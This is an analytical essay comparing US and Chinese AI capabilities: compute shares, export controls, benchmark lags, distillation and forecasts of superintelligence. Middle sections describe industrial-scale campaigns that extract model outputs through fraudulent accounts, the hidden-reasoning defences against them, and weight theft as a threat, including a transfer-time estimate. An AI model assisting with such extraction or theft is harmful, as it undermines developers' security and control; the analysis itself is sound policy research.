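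The smuggling figures partly support Anthropic's view that such workarounds keep Chinese models close to the frontier, because a third of a country's compute is a large share to lose. But they don't show how Chinese labs used the chips or how far behind the labs would be without them.

### Do the controls work?

The best evidence that the controls work is Chinese companies' strong demand for chips they can't buy. Sellers applied to send them 3.4 million chips in six months, when China had fewer than 2 million H100-equivalents in total. Some applicants may have asked for more than they needed because they expected to receive only part. But Chinese companies also pay smugglers up to twice the normal price, which they probably wouldn't do if Huawei could supply them.

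Huawei's chips have also been hard to use for training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch, and went back to Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that loosening the export controls would quickly undo their effect. It estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

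Huang argues that the controls have strengthened Nvidia's Chinese competitors. He called them a "failure" in May 2025, by which time Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 to 50 per cent in roughly four years, as Silicon UK's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Hits Out At US Chip Export Controls* reported. Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips, but there is evidence for his view. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China. Shares in Moore Threads, which Washington had blacklisted two years earlier, rose 500 per cent when the company listed in Shanghai that December, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

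Chinese developers are also getting more practice with domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips now run popular models for users and are beginning to train new ones. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. Every such project exposes faults in Huawei's software that the company's engineers can then fix.

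But China would probably have pursued self-reliance anyway. Its 2017 AI plan already named hardware as a weakness, and Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed them again. The Institute for Progress adds that Huawei can't meet existing demand, so selling American chips to China would do little to slow Huawei down.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of control as one. Restrictions on chips help Huawei by leaving it a large home market with little foreign competition. Restrictions on memory and chipmaking tools stop it from producing enough for that market. So far the second effect has been much larger. Huawei nearly doubled its production in 2026, but its output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, and much of its earlier production used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

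The controls have therefore widened the American lead, and will probably continue to do so until at least 2028. But they may also help China build an industry that America can't restrict in the 2030s. Ding's warning about this risk matters more the longer superintelligence takes to arrive.

### What a national total hides

America's 72 per cent is split among several projects. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. Google alone has about a quarter, which it divides among its AI lab, its other products and its cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies like these.

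Companies use much of their compute to answer chatbot questions, choose advertisements and recommend videos for customers instead of training new models. Epoch can't say which of the big owners' main uses takes the most compute. Chinese companies face the same demands with far fewer chips, and Blablová and Rahman describe their supply as divided among dozens of developers. A government that concentrated its chips in one project could do more than would be expected from its country's share of compute.

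Rated performance can also differ greatly from useful work. In one test, the same Nvidia system produced nearly five times as much text per second with one program as with another. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so H100-equivalents probably overstate how much useful work its chips do. But H100-equivalents also ignore memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a finished model can answer users, and Huawei's best chip may have as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's. China is therefore less far behind in running models than in training them, which matters if the contest depends on how widely each country uses AI.

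### Dependence on Taiwan

America designs most of the world's AI chips but manufactures few of them. TSMC makes the most advanced processors and does much of the packaging, mostly in Taiwan, and most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on new data centres, and additional factories take years to build. America's advantage in new chips therefore depends on Taiwan, which China claims and might blockade or invade.

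A blockade would also hurt China. Epoch estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the US economy, probably because so many Chinese factories put chips into phones, cars and other products. But that estimate covers the whole economy, and the effect on AI compute would be different. Nvidia would lose its main manufacturer, while SMIC and CXMT could continue to supply Huawei as long as they could maintain their foreign equipment.

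Even then, America would keep the chips it already had. It held roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's output this year could double that. At a million a year, Huawei would need decades to catch up, although older chips would gradually fail. If China had reached Epoch's optimistic figure of 12 to 18 million a year before the blockade began, it might need only a few years. The chip lead is fairly safe from a Taiwan crisis in the late 2020s, but less safe from one in the 2030s.

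## Comparing the models: how many months China is behind

American AI labs have far more chips than Chinese ones, but their best models are only months ahead. Most estimates from 2026 put the lead between three and ten months, and a few put it at weeks. The estimates differ because researchers measure the lead in different ways and compare different models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To say how far one model trails another, researchers need a single scale of ability, since no model is best at everything. The Epoch Capabilities Index builds one from many benchmarks. It relies on item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, the chance that a model solves a task is

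p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Epoch's version also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Because the method allows for difficulty, it can compare models that took different tests.

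Epoch AI converted scores into months by taking the best Chinese model available on each day and finding the last date when the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. It found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap was never less than four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat OpenAI's GPT-4.

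### From points to months

A gap in index points becomes a gap in time through a simple division:

months behind = 12 × gap in points / points the frontier gains per year

The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points. This is 16 months of progress at the slower pace and 7 months at the faster one. If the whole frontier moved at 25 points a year, scaling01's estimate for Anthropic alone, the gap would be less than 4 months. A faster frontier therefore shrinks the gap in months even when Chinese models come no closer in ability, a point the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also makes in *On Kimi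 K3*.

Epoch AI's direct count for open-weight models gives a shorter lag than this division. Epoch found a lag of four months, up from three between 2023 and October 2025. But it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if its score was not significantly worse than the older model's. Requiring a higher score would raise the lag to six months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, but the four-month figure and the seven-month average were calculated under different rules, so comparing them doesn't show that China is closing in.

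All these figures measure how long ago America was at China's present level. China will need the same amount of time to reach America's present level only if both countries improve at the same pace. Suppose China is 10 points behind, America gains 25 points a year and China gains 14. America was at China's level 4.8 months ago, but China will need 8.6 months to reach America's. The second figure matters more to an argument about who will reach a given level first, but it is a forecast, and scaling01's estimates of how long China would take to match Claude Mythos Preview ranged from about 7 to 14 months.

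### Why a gap of 3 per cent means little

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index used human preferences. People see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes give each model a rating, much as in chess. In March 2026 the best American model's rating was 2.7 per cent higher than the best Chinese model's. With ratings of around 1,500, that is about 40 points. The chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is

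1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where *d* is the difference in points, so people would choose the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage gap itself is arbitrary. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every rating, voters would behave exactly as before, but the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent.

Other percentages are just as hard to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. On a test with a maximum score, the percentage gap shrinks as both sides approach the top, even if the follower stays six months behind.

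### Kimi K3

The strongest case that China had caught up came with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China's lag had shrunk from six to eight months to weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

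Kimi K3 was very good at website coding, where its preference rating was 48 points above that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, slightly more than the overall American lead in Stanford's report. But it solved only about 39 per cent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics on which some American models scored close to 90 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

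The estimated lag therefore depends on the mix of tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, placed Kimi K3 behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Using that company's index, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. More than half of the index's weight goes to short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. scaling01 also used the first published results to calculate a preliminary Epoch-style score of 155.5, which implied a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, suggested three to five months in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, and Mowshowitz's median guess was six. The Epoch-style estimate is more informative about general ability because it covers more kinds of tasks and adjusts for their difficulty. It also put Kimi K3 exactly on the existing Chinese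 trend line, which suggests steady progress.

A comparison made on the day a Chinese model comes out also measures the gap at its smallest, because the backward-looking gap grows by a month every month until the next Chinese release. Kimi K3 scored about the same as GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released in early February, so it was about five months behind in July. By mid-September, Kimi K3's level of ability was more than seven months old. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index at that point with 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

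### Easy tests, familiar tests and hidden models

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters. The figures are percentages, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
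| Repairing real software, public test (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language, private test (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

All the leading models score so close to the maximum on the mathematics test that it can no longer distinguish between them. Scores on PortBench are still well below the maximum, and both American models scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

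PortBench is also private, so no developer could have trained a model on its questions. A developer can inflate a public score without cheating, because the questions and online discussions of them end up in training data, and because engineers work on the abilities that well-known tests reward. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro model appeared about two months behind the frontier in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them private. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 per cent of the time.

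CAISI is part of the American government, so outside confirmation is useful. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese labs may be teaching to the test without meaning to.

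Unreleased models can also hide a larger US lead. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, but the public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, only on 9 June. Going by public releases would date that ability three and a half months late. Chinese labs tend to release models quickly, so the delay mostly affects the American side. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate for this reason, though outsiders can only guess at the right correction.

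In September 2026, President Trump claimed that America was at least a year ahead. None of the backward-looking measurements from 2026 supports a lead that long. He would be right if America's unreleased models were much further ahead than ChinaTalk assumes, or if he meant how long China will need to match today's best American models, for which a year is within the range of forecasts.

### Why so much compute buys so little time

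The compute gap between the leading American and Chinese labs is wider than the sevenfold gap between the countries. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

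The main reason that this yields a lead of only months is diminishing returns. Ability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Meanwhile, labs keep getting more chips and better methods. If the product of the two, called effective compute, grows by a factor *g* every year, an advantage of *R* times as much compute is worth

lead in months = 12 × ln R / ln g

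The Institute for Progress concludes from past trends that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. This implies a *g* of about 13. A lab could reach that, for example, by each year using four times as many chips and methods slightly more than three times as efficient. With the same *g*, a tenfold advantage would produce a lead of 11 months, and doubling America's advantage from 16-fold to 32-fold would add only about three months.

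The calculation depends heavily on how quickly methods improve, and estimates of this vary widely. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall 60-fold in a year. At that rate, a Chinese lab that never got another chip could match a model trained on 16 times as much compute in about eight months. If the compute needed fell only threefold a year, matching that model would take two and a half years. One commenter on the post thought the 60-fold figure was too high and the threefold figure too low.

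China's actual lag is about half of the 13 months that the compute gap implies. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference to distillation, which it estimates shortens the lag by about 6.5 months, based partly on DeepSeek's published experiments. By the formula, that is equivalent to four times as much compute. This is consistent with Epoch's rougher guess that distillation makes training several times more efficient. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

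The agreement between these numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chinese labs also learn from published research and from former employees of other labs. If these sources help them much, either distillation accounts for less than 6.5 months or the starting figure of 13 months is too low.

### Published research, moving staff and efficiency

When a lab publishes a breakthrough, every other lab learns that it is possible and often roughly how to do it. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much compute to train as OpenAI's model, though its figure for OpenAI's model is speculative.

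Copying is still slow and expensive. A new training run may take three months, during which the leader keeps improving, and the copier has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy what worked elsewhere. But waiting can save money. According to ChinaTalk, American labs pay a premium for the newest training data and practice environments, which suppliers often sell to others for far less a few months later.

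Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge both to and from China. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. China still has plenty of talent. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that a growing number stay in China to work.

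Scarcity also encourages Chinese engineers to save compute, and DeepSeek has invented several important ways to do so. It publishes them, so American labs can use them on far more chips. American labs can also run more experiments, and some inventions save a larger share of compute in bigger models. Epoch seems right that efficiency alone is unlikely to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

### The evidence for distillation

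Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because the leader has no better model to learn from. American labs now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. A rival that trains on the finished answers gets some of the benefit without having to run the failed attempts.

Published experiments leave little doubt that distillation works. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, R1, and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. But distilled models still scored lower than R1 on graduate-level science questions. R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. A lab also seems to need to do its own reinforcement learning to achieve large-scale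 reasoning.

Anthropic's allegations have grown since February. In September 2026 the company reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign that targeted software engineering and other long tasks. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) cited disclosures by OpenAI and Google as well in her Senate testimony. CNAS (2026) reports that a White House memorandum in April described "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns based mainly in China. The White House later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on distilled data and on banned chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

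Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, found Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how to distil leading models, including against their owners' wishes. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI lab from distilling other companies' models, which suggests that the practice was at least tempting. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese news report that Zhang thought copying Claude could close the gap but would hardly let ByteDance overtake Claude.

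Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted technique, as does China's Commerce Ministry, which has rejected the accusations. The technique is widely accepted, but that doesn't answer the charge that companies used fraudulent accounts to get the data.

Outsiders can't examine the American companies' account records, so they can't confirm who sent the messages. They also can't see what Chinese labs trained on, or how good the models would have been without it. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but a model could learn this from text on the open internet. There is strong evidence that distillation happens on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of how many months it saves Chinese labs.

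New defences may provide a better test of how much distillation helps Chinese models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and have become better at spotting suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects them to find workarounds. If distillation advances Chinese models by six months and the defences hold, those models should fall noticeably further behind during 2027. The result will be hard to interpret, because Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad at almost the same time. The defences also hide less in programming, where customers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses.

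### Is the gap widening or narrowing?

| Measurement | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average for 2023 to 2025 | Best at each date | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| scaling01, July 2026, Epoch's method | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026, Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
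| Epoch AI, autumn 2026, as Tom's Hardware reports | GLM 5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The gap narrowed in the first half of 2026, was smallest when Kimi K3 appeared, and has widened since. In June, Fable 5 scored about 17 per cent higher than GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which put the US model 38 per cent higher, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the change comes from a revision of the index, which added tests that Chinese models do badly on. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to reach as much as nine months as chips and distilled data become harder to get. Measured in months, the autumn gap is close to the average since 2023, so it is too early to call the widening a lasting change.

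Chinese models come closest in website design, multi-step office tasks, and writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. They are much further behind in research mathematics and in turning software flaws into working attacks. The evidence conflicts on general software engineering, the ability most useful for automating AI research. ChinaTalk considers agentic coding the area where China is closest to America, and public tests support this. But GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as high as GPT-5.5 on PortBench. Because that test is private, it is probably a better guide than the public tests to performance on unpublished problems.

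## Forecasts of where superintelligence would emerge first

The forecast that America would reach superintelligence first depends mainly on how much compute each country's best-equipped project will have and how much faster research will go once AI does it. The most explicit version is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In its scenario, AI automates its own development and China never quite catches up. Many readers thought this underestimated China, and the group responded with an article called "Why America Wins".

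### The model and its inputs

The group estimated that in 2024 America had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent, and it expected these shares to hold through 2027. But a country's total matters less than how much compute a single project can use. Google, the best-equipped American company, had about 15 per cent of the world's compute, and DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent.

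The group therefore assumed, in China's favour, that Beijing would start merging its companies' chips in 2026 and soon have 10 per cent of world compute in one national project. American companies would stay separate, and the largest would have 15 to 20 per cent. That company would have 1.5 to 2 times the compute of the Chinese project, and China would trail by three to six months through 2028.

An advantage of that size amounts to a lead of only two to three months under the usual formula for converting compute into time, with effective compute growing 13-fold a year. The rest of the forecast lead would have to come from better methods or better AI researchers.

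| Input | Forecast in 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| American share of world compute | 75% | 72% |
| Chinese share | 15% | About 10% |
| Leading American project | 15–20% in 2026–27 | OpenAI had 10–15% at the end of 2025 |
| Leading Chinese project | 10%, mostly merged by 2027 | Top Chinese labs have about a sixteenth of the compute of top American ones |
| American lead | 3–6 months | Mostly 4–8 months in 2026 |

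The forecasts' American inputs have held up well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year while the world's total tripled. One more year at those rates would raise OpenAI's share of the total to between 13 and 20 per cent. Anthropic has also been concentrating compute, partly by renting an entire data centre from its competitor xAI. Epoch calls these estimates tentative, and it thanks two members of the AI Futures Project for feedback, so they aren't a fully independent check on the inputs.

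The assumed merger of Chinese labs is the forecast's weakest input. If one Chinese project already had 10 per cent of world compute, the best American labs would have about twice as much as their Chinese rival, not 16 times as much. A secret project would not appear in this comparison, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) so far covers only American developers. The forecast of a short lead was roughly right, but partly for the wrong reason, because Chinese labs stayed close without merging, apparently with help from distillation, published research, and smuggled or rented chips.

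### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Some readers objected that China has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The group replied that compute limits research much more than talent does, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model, AI multiplies the research workforce by 1,000, with every AI worker as good as the best humans, yet progress becomes only 25 times faster. The group argued that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would therefore barely matter.

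The arithmetic doesn't quite support this. A simple way to describe research is

speed = Lᵃ × K¹⁻ᵃ

where *L* is research labour, *K* is compute for experiments and *a* is the relative importance of labour. If a thousandfold increase in labour makes research 25 times faster, *a* is about 0.47. Four times as many researchers would then make research 1.9 times as fast, while twice as much compute would make it only 1.4 times as fast. Talent would win.

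The group also points to OpenAI, which spends six times as much on compute as on staff. If spending reflects importance, *a* is only about 0.14, and compute outweighs talent by 1.8 to 1.2. The true value is probably between 0.14 and 0.47. The AI workers are better than average human researchers, so 0.47 is too high, but much of OpenAI's compute serves customers, so 0.14 is probably too low. The forecast is more likely to hold if China has no such advantage in talent, and the group doubts that it has one, since America attracts researchers from around the world.

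### Would automated research widen the lead?

Automation could help the leader in two ways. Its AI researchers would be better than the follower's, and it would have more chips to run them on. But the follower would also have AI researchers, and it could keep copying. A simple model shows how these forces interact. Suppose the follower closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by copying. The gap then settles at

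G = (v − w) / c

where *v* is the pace of the leader's research, *w* is the pace of the follower's own research and *c* is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. The gap is measured in months of progress at the old pace. If *v* is 1, *w* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1, the follower is six months behind.

| What changes | Gap in ability, in months of old-pace progress | Lead in calendar months |
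|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| Both sides' research doubles in speed | 12 | 6 |
| Both sides' research and copying double in speed | 6 | 3 |
| Only the leader's research doubles in speed | 16 | 8 |
| Both sides' research doubles in speed and the leader halves the leaks | 24 | 12 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why people can disagree about whether automation widens a lead. If research doubles in speed on both sides but copying gets no faster, China remains six months behind in time but is twice as far behind in ability. If research kept speeding up, the gap in ability would keep growing.

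Leaks make the biggest difference in this example. Distillation works only on models that customers can use, so a company's best AI model for research would be harder to copy if the company used it only internally. The AI Futures Project doubts that leaks would stop by 2028, because security strict enough to prevent them would slow the leader's research. For example, many researchers would quit if their company moved them to a military base without phones.

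### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to extracts quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, and that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

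Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave little weight to these quick polls. Even real gains in individual productivity speed up a company's overall progress by less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only one part of research labour, experiments also need compute, and better algorithms are only part of AI progress.

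METR's estimate has other weaknesses. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This suggests he thinks rivals could copy at least some of what drives the acceleration.

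Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its basic training, so lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the same month, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a newer model began producing groundbreaking mathematics. METR calculated in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

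The sevenfold figure partly reflects a slow start. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of the company's progress in those years came from post-training. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

OpenAI attributes its acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses the sudden jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said it had achieved without significant AI assistance. Both companies' records show that progress has sped up, but the companies differ on how much AI contributed. Pachocki thinks AI's contribution could soon grow, and that a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027.

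A public test in July had more modest results. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. GPT-5.5 improved on that by only about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Both models are older than the ones Anthropic was using internally by October.

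All this evidence comes from American companies, so it can't show whether AI is speeding up research faster in America than in China. The closest Chinese evidence is the performance of released models, and Kimi K3 was on the existing Chinese trend line in July 2026. That doesn't rule out an acceleration inside Chinese labs, because Anthropic's own became clear only when METR included unreleased models. But Chinese labs have fewer chips for running AI researchers, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect there.

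### What could reverse the forecast

The theft of model weights could erase the lead within a day. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 100 megabits per second could copy in about 22 hours. In 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for China's benefit.

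Stolen weights would not give China more chips, however. If China drew level by stealing the best American model, but its research then ran at 60 per cent of the American pace, it would be almost five months of progress behind again after a year. In *AI 2027*, China steals a model and still fails to close the gap. A single theft would therefore matter most just before the end of the race, if the race has an end, while repeated thefts could keep China close throughout.

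A Chinese national project may be the more serious danger. If China merged two thirds of its present compute, the proportion the AI Futures Project assumed, the project would have nearly 7 per cent of the world total. An American leader with 15 to 20 per cent would have two to three times as much, which would give it a lead of about four or five months. Distillation might save China about that much time, so a merged project that continued to distil American models could pull almost level. Aschenbrenner gave a similar warning in Situational Awareness, comparing dismissing China to dismissing Google when ChatGPT came out. Google was competing seriously within a year and a half. But merging rival companies could cause delays, and Chinese chips of different makes are hard to combine in one training run.

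Looser limits on chip sales to China would have a similar effect without any merger. Sellers applied to send China 3.4 million chips, which would have almost tripled its compute. Enforcement matters as much as the rules, and the AI Futures Project thinks it could determine whether the American lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 or lasts beyond 2035.

One reader of "Why America Wins" was surprised that the scenario left out a war or blockade over Taiwan. Because America would keep its existing chips, a crisis in 2027 would probably delay superintelligence more than it would give China the lead. A crisis in the 2030s could both delay superintelligence and give China the lead.

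A new training method that needs much less compute is harder to predict. If a Chinese lab found one that needed only a sixteenth as much, it could match a leading American lab's effective compute. The advantage would last only while the method stayed secret, and DeepSeek usually publishes its methods.

Timing may be the most important factor. The AI Futures Project expected the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, and concedes that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s. By then China might make its own advanced chips, and its greater supply of electricity would count for more. Suppose America has a 90 per cent chance of being first if superintelligence comes before 2030, and a 50 per cent chance if it comes later. Someone who puts a 70 per cent chance on the early date should then give America a 78 per cent chance overall, while someone who puts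 20 per cent on it should give America 58 per cent.

A deliberate slowdown could also delay superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, which had forecast an American victory, now recommends a slowdown instead of a race. In its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up.

### When superintelligence might arrive

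METR's findings led several forecasters to expect superintelligence sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather do its research with only its AIs than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

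The group's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions.

| Date of forecast | What the AI Futures Project expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with median dates somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coding by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, previously late 2029) |
| August 2026 | A 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
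| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 |

The forecasts are for different milestones, so their dates aren't fully comparable. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the 2034 forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the first move back towards earlier dates to faster progress in coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the group's earlier method of extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete. It was unclear what task length, if any, would mean that AI could replace all of a company's programmers.

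Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he predicted in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

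The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, well into the period that the AI Futures Project thinks would favour China.

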